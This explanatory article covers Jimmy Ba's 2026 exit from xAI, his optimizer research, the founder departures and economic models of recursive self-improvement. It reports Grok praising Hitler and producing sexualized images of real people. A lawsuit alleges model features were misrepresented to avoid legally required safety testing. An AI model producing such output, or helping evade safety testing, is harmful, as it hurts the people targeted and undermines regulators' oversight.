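# Jimmy Ba's departure from xAI in February 2026 and his forecast of recursive self-improvement

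## Who Jimmy Ba is and what he wrote when he left

Jimmy Ba is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who helped found xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, in 2023. He led research at the company, which trains some of the largest AI models. On 10 February 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving. Much of the post thanked colleagues, but it also predicted that "recursive self improvement loops likely go live in the next 12mo", or by about 10 February 2027. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Mathematicians and computer scientists have argued about it since the 1960s, for most of that time as a distant possibility.

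### Toronto

Ba took all his degrees at the University of Toronto. His web page lists a bachelor's degree in 2011 and a master's in 2014, under Brendan Frey and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, and a doctorate under Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer and later Nobel laureate. The Vector Institute, a Toronto center for AI research that also recruited him, announced that he would spend a year at MIT before starting as an assistant professor in 2018. His stated long-term goal was to build "general problem-solving machines with human-like efficiency and adaptability", and most of his papers are about methods for training neural networks. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization that funded his chair, lists one of his last papers before xAI, *Large language models are human-level prompt engineers*, on its page *Jimmy Ba*. In the paper, a language model writes and selects instructions for language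 models, a job that people had done by hand.

Press accounts disagree on whether he still has a post at the university. The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) describes him as someone who "previously served as an assistant professor", while The Varsity (2026), Toronto's student newspaper, calls him a current professor. The university's records support The Varsity. The University of Toronto's *Department of Computer Science announces promotion of eight faculty members* lists Ba's promotion to associate professor with tenure on 1 July 2024, a year after he went to xAI, and the university's *Appointments and Status Changes Report* (2024) has the same entry. A copy of the university's staff directory from March 2026, the month after he left xAI, still lists him at that rank. The Decoder's wording is literally accurate, but he stopped being an assistant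 professor because he was promoted. He had taken leave to join xAI, and the directory does not record leave, so it does not show whether he has returned to teaching.

### Adam and layer normalization

Ba is best known for a paper he wrote as a student about how to train neural networks. A neural network is a very large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and training means finding good values for them. A computer runs the network on a small batch of examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and calculates the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the error changes as each parameter changes. It then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the error and repeats the process with another batch. The optimizer is the rule that uses the gradient to determine these adjustments.

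The simplest optimizer moves each parameter by a fixed multiple of its gradient. That works badly when gradients differ a lot in size, because a multiple small enough to stop the steep parameters from overshooting leaves the shallow ones almost where they were. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave every parameter its own step size, which the optimizer works out from that parameter's recent gradients. (Diederik Kingma and Ba contributed equally and tossed a coin, over a video call, for whose name came first.)

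Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter. With $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$, they are an average of the gradient, $m_t$, and an average of its square, $v_t$:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

Both averages start at zero, which pulls their early values too close to zero. Adam corrects for this by dividing:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t} \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

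Then the parameter $\theta$ moves:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Kingma and Ba suggested a step size of $\alpha = 0.001$. They also suggested $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, which control how slowly old values fade from the averages, and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, which prevents division by zero.

The first step shows what the formula does. At that point $m_1 = (1-\beta_1)\, g_1$, and the correction divides by the same $(1-\beta_1)$, so $\hat m_1 = g_1$. In the same way $\hat v_1 = g_1^2$. The parameter therefore changes by

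$$-\alpha\, \frac{g_1}{|g_1| + \epsilon} \approx -\alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_1)$$

The size of the gradient cancels and only its sign is left. A gradient of 100 and a gradient of 0.01 both move the parameter by almost exactly 0.001. The simple rule, with the same $\alpha$, would have moved it by 0.1 and 0.00001 respectively. The step falls slightly short of 0.001 because of $\epsilon$. A gradient as small as $\epsilon$ produces only half a step, and a gradient of zero produces none. Without the correction for the zero start, the first step at these settings would be about three times as large.

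On later steps, the size of the move depends on how consistent the gradients are. If the second gradient equals the first, the parameter moves by 0.001 again. If it has the same size but the opposite sign, the average gradient nearly cancels but the average squared gradient does not, so the parameter moves only a nineteenth as far. Kingma and Ba called the ratio $\hat m_t / \sqrt{\hat v_t}$, with "a slight abuse of terminology", a signal-to-noise ratio. Near a good solution, gradients from successive batches tend to point in different directions, so the steps get shorter without a preset schedule.

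Their theoretical analysis covered only convex problems, roughly those with a single valley to descend into. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the case for using Adam on networks was experimental. It was a good case, partly because Adam did well on different kinds of data. In a test on classifying handwritten digits, ordinary gradient descent with momentum beat another method, AdaGrad. On film reviews, where most entries in the data are zero, AdaGrad won by a wide margin. Adam roughly matched the winner both times. By July 2023 the paper had 95,460 citations on ResearchGate, and Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, called it the most-cited paper in artificial intelligence.

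His other widely used method dates from two years later and deals with the numbers inside the network. A network passes signals through a series of layers, and a change in one layer's output can upset the next layer's input, which slows training. An earlier technique, batch normalization, rescales each signal using its average over a batch of examples, but this depends on the size of the batch and is awkward for text, where sentences differ in length. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, took the average across all the units of a layer on a single example instead. If $a_i$ is the input to unit $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the inputs across the layer, the method replaces $a_i$ with

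$$\frac{a_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

and then lets the network learn how far to stretch and shift the result. Inputs of 1, 2 and 3 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do inputs of 100, 200 and 300. As with Adam, the trick is to throw away scale. The computation is the same in training and in use, and it works on one example at a time. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), an account of the type of network behind today's chatbots, still presents it as a standard component, with the same argument about sequences of varying length.

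### xAI

Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023 with a website listing twelve men, including himself. Metz and McBride named Ba as one of the best-known hires. The ten others, as listed in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk launches new AI company xAI*, were Igor Babuschkin, Zihang Dai, Kyle Kosic, Manuel Kroiss, Ross Nordeen, Toby Pohlen, Christian Szegedy, Tony Wu, Greg Yang and Guodong Zhang. Wu was Ba's former student, and Ba's publication list includes papers with Wu, Zhang, Yang and Szegedy. Szegedy had also coauthored the paper on batch normalization, a technique Ba set out to improve on in 2016. The launch statement, which *Elon to explain the universe* reproduces, credited the team with methods including Adam and layer normalization.

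Ba oversaw a large part of xAI and reported directly to Musk, according to The Varsity, which drew on reporting by Business Insider; in the summer of 2025 he was head of research, safety and enterprise. Business Today's *Elon Musk's xAI sees co-founder exit, Jimmy Ba bids farewell* (2026) credits him with work on Grok 3 and Grok 4, two generations of the company's chatbot model. When he wrote about where AI research was heading, he had seen only one leading laboratory from the inside.

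### The farewell post

Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, puts Ba's announcement on a Tuesday, which was 10 February. Business Chief's *Elon Musk's xAI* gives 11 February. Time zones account for the difference. Business Today, in India, reported the news at 12:09 p.m. on 11 February, which was 10:39 p.m. on the 10th in California, so Ba had posted before then. Business Chief also dates Wu's resignation a day later than Nolan does, to the 10th instead of Monday the 9th, as one would expect if its writer read the posts in a time zone several hours ahead.

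Ba began by saying it was his last day, and described xAI's mission as moving humanity up the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they can harness. He thanked Musk for bringing the founders together, said he was proud of the team and would stay close to it as a friend, and called the people and the camaraderie "the real treasures at this place". He made no complaint and named no new employer. His exit came days after Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, took over xAI. Press reports and Musk later gave less friendly accounts of it.

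Ba then wrote that, with the right tools, people were heading into an age of "100x productivity". The claim is hard to assess because he did not say whose productivity he meant, how he would measure it or when the age would begin. A hundredfold increase in lines of code would be very different from a hundredfold increase in useful research.

The forecast about recursive self-improvement is more definite, at least in its timing. "Likely" ordinarily means better than even odds. Software engineers say "go live" when they switch a system on for real use, so he seems to have meant something running at a company, not a demonstration or a design. But he named no company and gave no test for deciding whether a loop had started. The Decoder softened the claim slightly, reporting that such loops "could" go live within the year.

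His own plan was to "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", an optimizer researcher's joke. An optimizer uses a gradient to determine which way to move, and Adam rescales each gradient before using it. He meant that he wanted to step back and work out again which direction to go in, which only loosely explains why he left.

He ended by predicting that 2026 would be "insane" and probably the busiest and "most consequential" year for humanity's future. This prediction is closely tied to his forecast of recursive self-improvement, since all but about six weeks of that forecast's twelve-month window fell in 2026. If AI systems did begin to improve themselves in that time, his claim about the year would seem much less exaggerated. He gave no other reason to believe it.

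### Recursive self-improvement

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In 1965 Good asked his readers to imagine an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. His argument starts from a machine that already outdoes people at everything, but recursive self-improvement now means, more loosely, that AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Definitions differ on how much humans still do, from most of the thinking to none of it, but all of them require the improved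 system to do some of the further improving.

Optimizer design, the work that made Ba's name, offers an example of AI improving AI without being recursive. *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) still treats Adam and a newer method called Muon as optimizers that a researcher would ordinarily try on a new kind of network. But it gives part of the design work to an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps. The agent watches a training run and rewrites the optimizer's code as the run goes on, for instance when the error suddenly jumps. On image and text tasks for which nobody had tuned a recipe, the agent matched or beat the best off-the-shelf option. For the process to count as recursive, the networks trained this way would have to make the next agent better at rewriting optimizers.

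## Why he left: his own words, press reports and Musk's account

Ba did not say in his farewell post why he was leaving xAI, and neither did Tony Wu, the cofounder who had resigned a day earlier. Reuters reported in *Two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resign, joining exodus* (2026) that both men thanked Musk and gave no details of their next plans. Everything else about Ba's reasons comes from journalists citing unnamed sources and from Musk, who was preparing to take the company public. A former employee who is suing xAI has since described Ba much more harshly.

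### The order of events

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, eight days before Ba announced his exit. According to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026), it paid in shares, at prices that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Musk said he wanted to build data centers in orbit. According to Nolan, skeptics pointed out that the merger also met xAI's more immediate need for enormous sums to spend on chips, electricity and infrastructure. Musk reportedly intended to take the combined company public as early as June. Departing founders can worry investors, so he had a reason to present the departures as part of a plan.

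Wu, who led the reasoning team, resigned on Monday 9 February and Ba on Tuesday. On Wednesday Musk told an all-hands meeting that xAI would have four divisions. Bloomberg, in *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026), listed them as the Grok chatbot and its voice product, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a software company that AI agents would run. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," Musk told the staff.

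Musk was blunter on 12 March, when he wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported the post and the exit of Guodong Zhang, the cofounder in charge of image generation. The last of the founders Musk had recruited left on 27 March. In May, according to a headline in *xAI*, DoNews' Chinese news index, Musk dissolved xAI as a separate company and renamed it SpaceXAI.

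Press reports count either eleven or twelve founders, depending on whether they include Musk. In February, Reuters and Nolan wrote that half of the twelve had left. The six who remained were Musk and five of the eleven people he had recruited. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, counted only cofounders "not named Musk" and found that nine of eleven had left by 16 March.

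The dates below come from Nolan, The Next Web, Bloomberg and DoNews. None of them dates Zihang Dai's exit, but it can be inferred from the number of departures. Seven founders had left by 27 February, and Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that two more left in the week of Zhang's announcement. One was Zhang, and the other can only have been Dai.

| Founder | Left | Role or circumstances | Recruits remaining |
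|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Mid-2024 | Oversaw infrastructure; went to OpenAI | 10 |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | Had come from Google | 9 |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | Chief engineer; started a venture capital firm | 8 |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Had Lyme disease; became an informal adviser | 7 |
| Tony Wu | 9 February 2026 | Led the reasoning team | 6 |
| Jimmy Ba | 10 February 2026 | Had led research and safety | 5 |
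| Toby Pohlen | About 27 February 2026 | Led Macrohard for a few weeks | 4 |
| Guodong Zhang | 12 March 2026 | Oversaw image generation | 3 |
| Zihang Dai | Same week as Zhang | Researcher | 2 |
| Manuel Kroiss | By 26 March 2026 | Led pretraining | 1 |
| Ross Nordeen | 27 March 2026 | Musk's "right-hand operator" | 0 |

All eleven co-founders left, eight of them within about ten weeks, so the cause probably goes beyond Ba's own circumstances. The Next Web went further, arguing that xAI's problems were organizational because every founder had "chosen to leave" a company with plenty of money and computing power. But how many of them really chose to leave is in dispute. Yang was ill, and Zhang, according to the Financial Times, had lost his main duties before he left. The run of exits is good evidence that xAI was an unstable place to work, but weak evidence about what happened to any one person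 there.

### Pressure over the models

The most widely repeated explanation comes from the Financial Times. According to Reuters, the newspaper reported that Ba resigned after tensions in the technical team over demands to improve xAI's models, as Musk pushed to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan, also citing the Financial Times, wrote that xAI's "companions", chatbots that people use for company, had attracted less use than xAI expected, and that Musk was frustrated. xAI was also trying to sell coding agents in competition with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which both already had a following.

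Reuters and Nolan do not name anyone who described these tensions. Ba did not immediately reply when Reuters asked him about the Financial Times report. The day after Ba's post, Nolan wrote that the exact reasons for the departures were "unclear".

Theo Wayt, a reporter at the technology news site The Information, reached much the same explanation from his own reporting. The week before the resignations, he wrote that Musk was dissatisfied with progress on Grok. After them, he wrote that when Musk concentrates on a problem, "heads will usually roll", either because he fires people or because he makes them so miserable that they quit. Wayt thought this seemed to have happened again, and he expected more senior people to leave in the coming weeks. They did, which slightly supports his explanation, though someone who blamed the merger could have made the same prediction.

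Musk later said publicly that xAI "was not built right", and in March he acknowledged, according to The Next Web, that its coding tools could not compete with Claude Code or Codex. He was still saying something similar in August, when SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) cites a report in The Information, based on five anonymous insiders, that Musk told Cursor's staff xAI had "fallen behind".

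Musk was almost certainly unhappy with xAI's products, but it is less clear that this led to Ba's departure. Musk made his March and August remarks after Ba had left, and they were about the whole company. Only the February reporting connects the poor performance to Ba's resignation, and readers cannot check who its sources were.

### The transfer of his duties

Ba had run a large part of xAI, but The Varsity, citing Business Insider, reported that by the new year the company had moved most of his responsibilities, including safety, to Wu and Zhang. His farewell post gave no hint of this. If the report is right, Ba had already lost most of his job when he resigned.

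Two other sources help to date the handover. Devin Kim, an engineer who is suing xAI over his dismissal, says Ba was his supervisor and told him in September 2025 that they should part ways (Bellan, 2026, *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety*). If so, Ba still had authority over senior technical staff in mid-September. By 23 November, *xAI*, an organization chart of the company (Wayt, 2025), described Wu and Zhang as two of the company's most important figures and noted that Musk had promoted them that year. The handover therefore probably took place in the autumn and may have been well advanced by late November, although only Business Insider links the promotions to Ba's duties.

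This would make the job titles in the February coverage a few months out of date. Nolan described Ba as a cofounder who "led research and safety efforts", and The Daily Beast called him "research and safety lead". He had held both responsibilities in the summer of 2025. It is unclear whether he kept any part of them until February, since Business Insider referred to most of his duties, not all.

Ba may have quit because his responsibilities had gone to colleagues a few months earlier, which would fit the reports that Musk was disappointed with his models' performance. He may also have already planned to leave and handed over his work gradually, as a professor on leave from a university reasonably could. The Varsity's summary of Business Insider's report does not include who proposed the change or how Ba took it.

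Wu was one of the people who replaced Ba, and he resigned a day before Ba did. Zhang, who reportedly took over both men's responsibilities, left in March. Wu's resignation also makes it harder to argue that Musk simply lost confidence in Ba and replaced him with people he trusted more. All three exits would make sense if Musk was moving the same work from one cofounder to the next because the results kept disappointing him. In that case, Ba's departure would reflect Musk's impatience at least as much as Ba's performance.

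### Resigned or pushed out

On Wednesday 11 February, Musk wrote on X that xAI had reorganized "to improve speed of execution", which "required parting ways with some people". He added that the company was hiring aggressively. Gairola (2026), in *Elon Musk Addresses xAI Exodus, Announces Reorganization*, noted that Musk did not say how many people he meant or whether they had left voluntarily.

At the all-hands meeting he put it more gently. The Deep Dive's *xAI Confirms Layoffs During Reorganization as Half of Founding Team Departs* quotes him as telling staff that the company had reached "a certain scale", and that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones. The quoted remarks do not name the two founders who had resigned that week, though listeners who knew of the resignations would naturally have thought of them. He could also have meant others, since at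 least ten engineers had publicly announced their exits in the preceding week, although some of them had left earlier.

Bloomberg reported that Musk restructured the company after the two founders left, which makes the new divisions look like a response to losing them. But Musk wrote on Wednesday that the reorganization had happened "a few days ago", which, taken literally, means before the resignations or at about the same time. The reorganization could then have been the reason Wu and Ba left. Musk's wording is too loose to settle the matter, and he may have wanted to suggest that he acted first, because it is better for a chief executive to have removed people than to have lost them shortly before a stock offering.

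The Varsity went furthest in suggesting that Ba was forced out. Its article on Ba, Wu and Zhang, who all have ties to the University of Toronto, describes them as "dramatically ousted" and says that Musk reportedly blamed them and other senior engineers for Grok's weak performance. The paper had good support for this in Zhang's case, quoting the Financial Times' report that he left after Musk blamed him for problems with the coding product and "relieved" him "of his primary duties". There is no equivalent report about Ba, and the paper relied on Musk's general complaints and Business Insider's report of the earlier transfer of responsibilities. The article also says that Ba and Wu "announced their departures", which is a safer description. xAI sent an automated reply that read "Legacy Media Lies", and neither Ba nor Musk answered the paper's questions.

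Ba's friendly tone is only weak evidence that he wasn't pushed out. People who lose a power struggle at a company often thank the owner when they leave, and a founder would normally have shares whose value depends on the company doing well. His tone does make an open quarrel in the final week less likely, because he wrote that he would stay close to the team as a friend, and someone in a bitter dispute would probably have left that out.

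The merger may also explain Ba's exit, though no one in the reports links the two. He left just over a week after SpaceX bought xAI, and founders often leave after an acquisition. A rival's offer is also possible but hard to believe, because he did not announce a new job. He would have had options, since The Next Web reported that Meta had offered leading AI researchers packages worth up to $300 million over four years.

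Ba most likely resigned from a job that had already shrunk, at a time when Musk was dissatisfied with the work and was reorganizing the company around other people. He may have decided to leave on his own or after Musk told him to, and even the people involved can find it hard to tell which. No named person has said that Musk dismissed him.

### The safety reading

Some coverage grouped Ba with researchers who left AI companies around that time with public warnings. Newspapers described him as a safety chief, and he resigned while predicting recursive self-improvement loops within a year. Many people who write about such loops consider them dangerous, so his resignation can sound like a warning.

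xAI had also given a safety chief plenty to object to. In the summer of 2025 Grok praised Hitler and produced violent and sexual threats. Around the turn of the year, people used it to make sexualized images of real people without their consent, including children, and authorities in several countries opened criminal investigations. If Ba had resigned over either episode, few people would have been surprised.

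But he did not say so. In his post, he was enthusiastic about what was coming and expressed no worry about xAI or AI in general. The timing also fits poorly. Ba was head of safety during the Hitler episode and stayed for about seven months afterward. By the time of the image scandal, if Business Insider is right, Wu and Zhang had most of the responsibility for safety.

Kim's lawsuit suggests that Ba did not leave in protest. Kim joined the team that refines Grok after its initial training in 2024, and later led research tooling. He sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court on 9 June 2026, as reported by Bellan and by Bloomberg in *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). According to the complaint, Kim repeatedly warned that the company was neglecting safety, and was particularly concerned that Grok could foment discrimination and help spread information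 about weapons of mass destruction. He was due to present his findings to the company's leadership in the week of 15 September 2025. Before he could, he alleges, Ba called him into a meeting and fired him without a satisfactory reason.

Bellan, who read the complaint, reported several specific allegations about Ba:

- Ba once told Kim that "AI will kill us all anyway", and strongly opposed safety measures because he wanted xAI to reach superintelligence first.
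- In about August 2025 he misrepresented features of a model called Grok Code 1 in order to avoid testing that European law required, until Musk intervened.
- He indicated that he would sooner release a model that was unsafe than one that performed poorly.

These are one side's claims in a dispute over a dismissal, and Kim is seeking damages. Bellan asked Ba for comment but had not printed a reply from him, and xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond. Kim has experience with the subject. At his previous employer, Scale AI, he led a project producing training data for systems that detect harmful content. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, named him its president in the week before Bellan's article.

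The complaint divides blame too neatly between Musk and Ba. Kim's lawyers describe Musk as a chief executive who told xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and Ba as the subordinate who ignored him. The Varsity reported that Grok's outbursts in the summer of 2025 followed a system update by Musk, who wanted the chatbot to be more "politically incorrect". Ba may have resisted safety work, but Musk's decisions seem to have contributed to the best-known failure of that period.

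If Kim's allegations are false, the case that Ba left in protest over safety is only slightly stronger, because there is still no evidence for it. He may have had misgivings and kept them to himself out of courtesy or for legal reasons, but the same could be said of almost anyone who leaves an AI company quietly. If the allegations are true, Ba left believing that AI was extremely dangerous and that xAI should build it quickly anyway. That would be consistent with the excitement in his post predicting recursive self-improvement.

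### What Ba has done since

Ba does not appear to have announced a new company or employer by early December 2026, almost ten months after he left. He also does not seem to have replied publicly to the Financial Times' account of his exit or to Kim's allegations.

The only position he is known to have held after leaving xAI is at the University of Toronto, where The Varsity described him in March as a current professor. The paper reported that, according to his website, he kept supervising graduate students there throughout his time at xAI. He seems to have stopped teaching regular courses before xAI began in 2023. The Varsity found student reviews of his courses up to 2022 and did not report any classes after he left the company.

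Several of Ba's former colleagues have been more visible. Constantin (2026), in *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future*, reported on 24 November that Zhang, Dai and Kroiss had started a forecasting company with $100 million of Zhang's own money, and that Babuschkin had raised $1.1 billion in August for another company, River AI. Constantin did not link Ba to either company.

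## What the forecast claims and what theory says about such loops

Ba does not seem to have explained his one-sentence forecast since he posted it. It could mean only that AI helps people build better AI, which was already true in February 2026, or that AI will take over the job entirely, which would be one of the most important events in the history of technology. Economists have worked out that a loop in which AI improves AI could speed up or slow down, depending largely on a number that nobody has measured well.

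### What would count as a loop

A loop needs at least two rounds of improvement, because the model improved in the first round has to do some of the work in the second. Ba's plural "loops" could refer to loops at several companies or to several loops inside one company.

Going live implies a starting date, but the automation of AI research may not have a clear one. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that it probably won't happen as one recognizable event, and that nearly all of it will take place out of public view. The twelve-month forecast also covers only the start of the loops, so a loop that began in January 2027 and achieved very little would still make Ba right. A year without such a loop wouldn't by itself prove him wrong, because he said "likely", and an event with a 60% chance fails to happen two times in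 five.

The term "recursive self-improvement" is even less settled. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) complain that people use it inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which could include almost every technology in history. In a June 2026 paper, Anthropic reserved it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) uses it for AI systems that "help train their successors", and noted that OpenAI had published a piece about "RSI" without expanding the abbreviation.

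*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, describes the same split among the leading companies. Some count any feedback from AI into model improvement as recursive self-improvement, while others require full autonomy. Musk uses the term for a gradual process, and said in March that at xAI "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop".

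Ba's sentence has at least three possible readings. The names used for them below are neither his nor standard in the field. Ba named no company, so any leading laboratory could fulfill the forecast.

| Reading | Meaning | Test by 10 February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted | AI helps human researchers | Staff routinely use the current model to build its successor, and the successor is better at that work |
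| Directed | AI carries out most research tasks under human direction | AI completes more than half of the laboratory's AI research and engineering from high-level instructions, weighted by the staff time the work would take, and new models raise the share |
| Closed | AI designs its successor without needing people | The laboratory could withdraw its researchers for a whole model generation, and the next model would be no later and no worse |

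Whether a loop is closed depends on what AI can do, not on whom the company employs. Cunningham and colleagues make the same distinction, since regulation or habit might lead a company to keep researchers whom AI could replace. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a loop has closed.

Laboratories had passed the assisted test before Ba wrote. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with staff from leading AI companies. Those companies were already using their best models to build better ones, and each new generation took over tasks that people had done. A successful researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Ba's own colleagues were probably using models this way every day, so he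 is unlikely to have been predicting it.

Ba's wording doesn't settle which kind of loop he meant, but a directed loop is more likely. His prediction of "100x productivity" suggests that he expected people to keep working, though a closed loop would better fit his claim that 2026 would be so consequential.

None of the three tests requires progress to get faster. A laboratory could hand all its research to AI, and each improvement could still take longer than the last.

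### How a loop speeds up or runs down

Forethought, a research nonprofit, explains why with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose a company has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and that two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

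Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two AI researchers finish in a month and a half, and the doublings keep getting shorter. Research gets harder in both cases, but here the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

The standard mathematical version comes from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe growth in whole economies. Let $A$ be software efficiency, meaning how much useful work AI gets out of a given amount of computing, and let $R$ be research effort. The growth rate of $A$ is

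$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much the pace of progress increases with research effort. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

As long as people do the research, $R$ grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. $R$ is then proportional to $A$, and the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. It rises as $A$ rises only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or in other words if the ratio

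$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

is above 1. This ratio is the returns to research: the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far.

For example, if $\beta$ is 1, so that $\lambda$ equals $r$, and the first doubling takes 12 months, each later doubling takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. At $r = 1.2$, the next two take about 10.4 and 9.1 months. At $r = 0.7$, they take about 14.8 and 18.2 months. At $r = 1$, every doubling takes 12 months.

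The doublings at $r = 1.2$ can't continue forever, because their durations would add up to about 93 months, at which point efficiency would be infinite. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that $r$ must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are.

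In this example, efficiency doubles in the first 12 months in both the explosive ($r = 1.2$) and fizzling ($r = 0.7$) cases. By then the pace of progress has risen by about 15% in the explosive case and fallen by about 19% in the fizzling one. If a closed loop had started on the day Ba posted, it would reach that point as his forecast expired. The difference in pace would be hard to measure, since the estimates of annual software progress that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, depending partly on what they cover.

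The starting speed also matters a lot in the short run, and software could improve dramatically even if progress later fizzles. Forethought considers a case in which full automation has already cut the doubling time to one month. Even at $r = 0.7$, software then becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year, before progress slows substantially. (Forethought sets $\lambda$ to 1 instead of $\beta$, so each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, compared with 23% in the example above.)

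A fast start is plausible because a company could run many AI researchers at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, a token being a word or a piece of one. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours of work. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would be enough for 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models. That may be wrong, because the first AI researchers might need enormous amounts of computing power for each useful idea.

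### Estimates of r

Economists estimate $r$ from the past, when people did the research. If software efficiency has grown at a steady rate, rising effort must have exactly offset rising difficulty, which means $\lambda$ times the growth rate of $R$ equals $\beta$ times the growth rate of $A$. So $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) provides the most recent estimate. Software efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year (0.92 in natural logarithms), and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold (0.86). Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives 1.07, barely above the threshold for explosive growth.

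Other estimates come from two Forethought papers, the second of which is *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), published by the research group Epoch AI, provides further estimates. Tadepalli collected most of the figures below. Where the sources give a probability level, the ranges cover 90% or 95%.

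| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought, first paper | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Forethought, second paper | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

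Most of the six central estimates are above 1, but they are not all independent. Half of them concern computer vision, and Forethought's first figure is Epoch AI's. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. That is the most relevant field, but Ho and Whitfill measured research effort there by counting published papers, which are a poor guide to what happens inside OpenAI. They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget, and those figures imply an $r$ of about 0.96.

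The estimates of $r$ could be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. If so, the true $r$ is lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise $r$. Ho and Whitfill also doubt the underlying economic model, which Jones designed for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, not for a workforce that grows a thousandfold.

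Forethought's second paper simulates how fast progress would become, which requires even more guesswork. A commenter on the LessWrong forum objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses from five lab employees, and worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

If the central estimates are right, progress would accelerate quickly but not instantly. Chan and colleagues average three of these estimates to get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, and start with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. By the same arithmetic, it would be only about 2.7 times as fast after 12 months.

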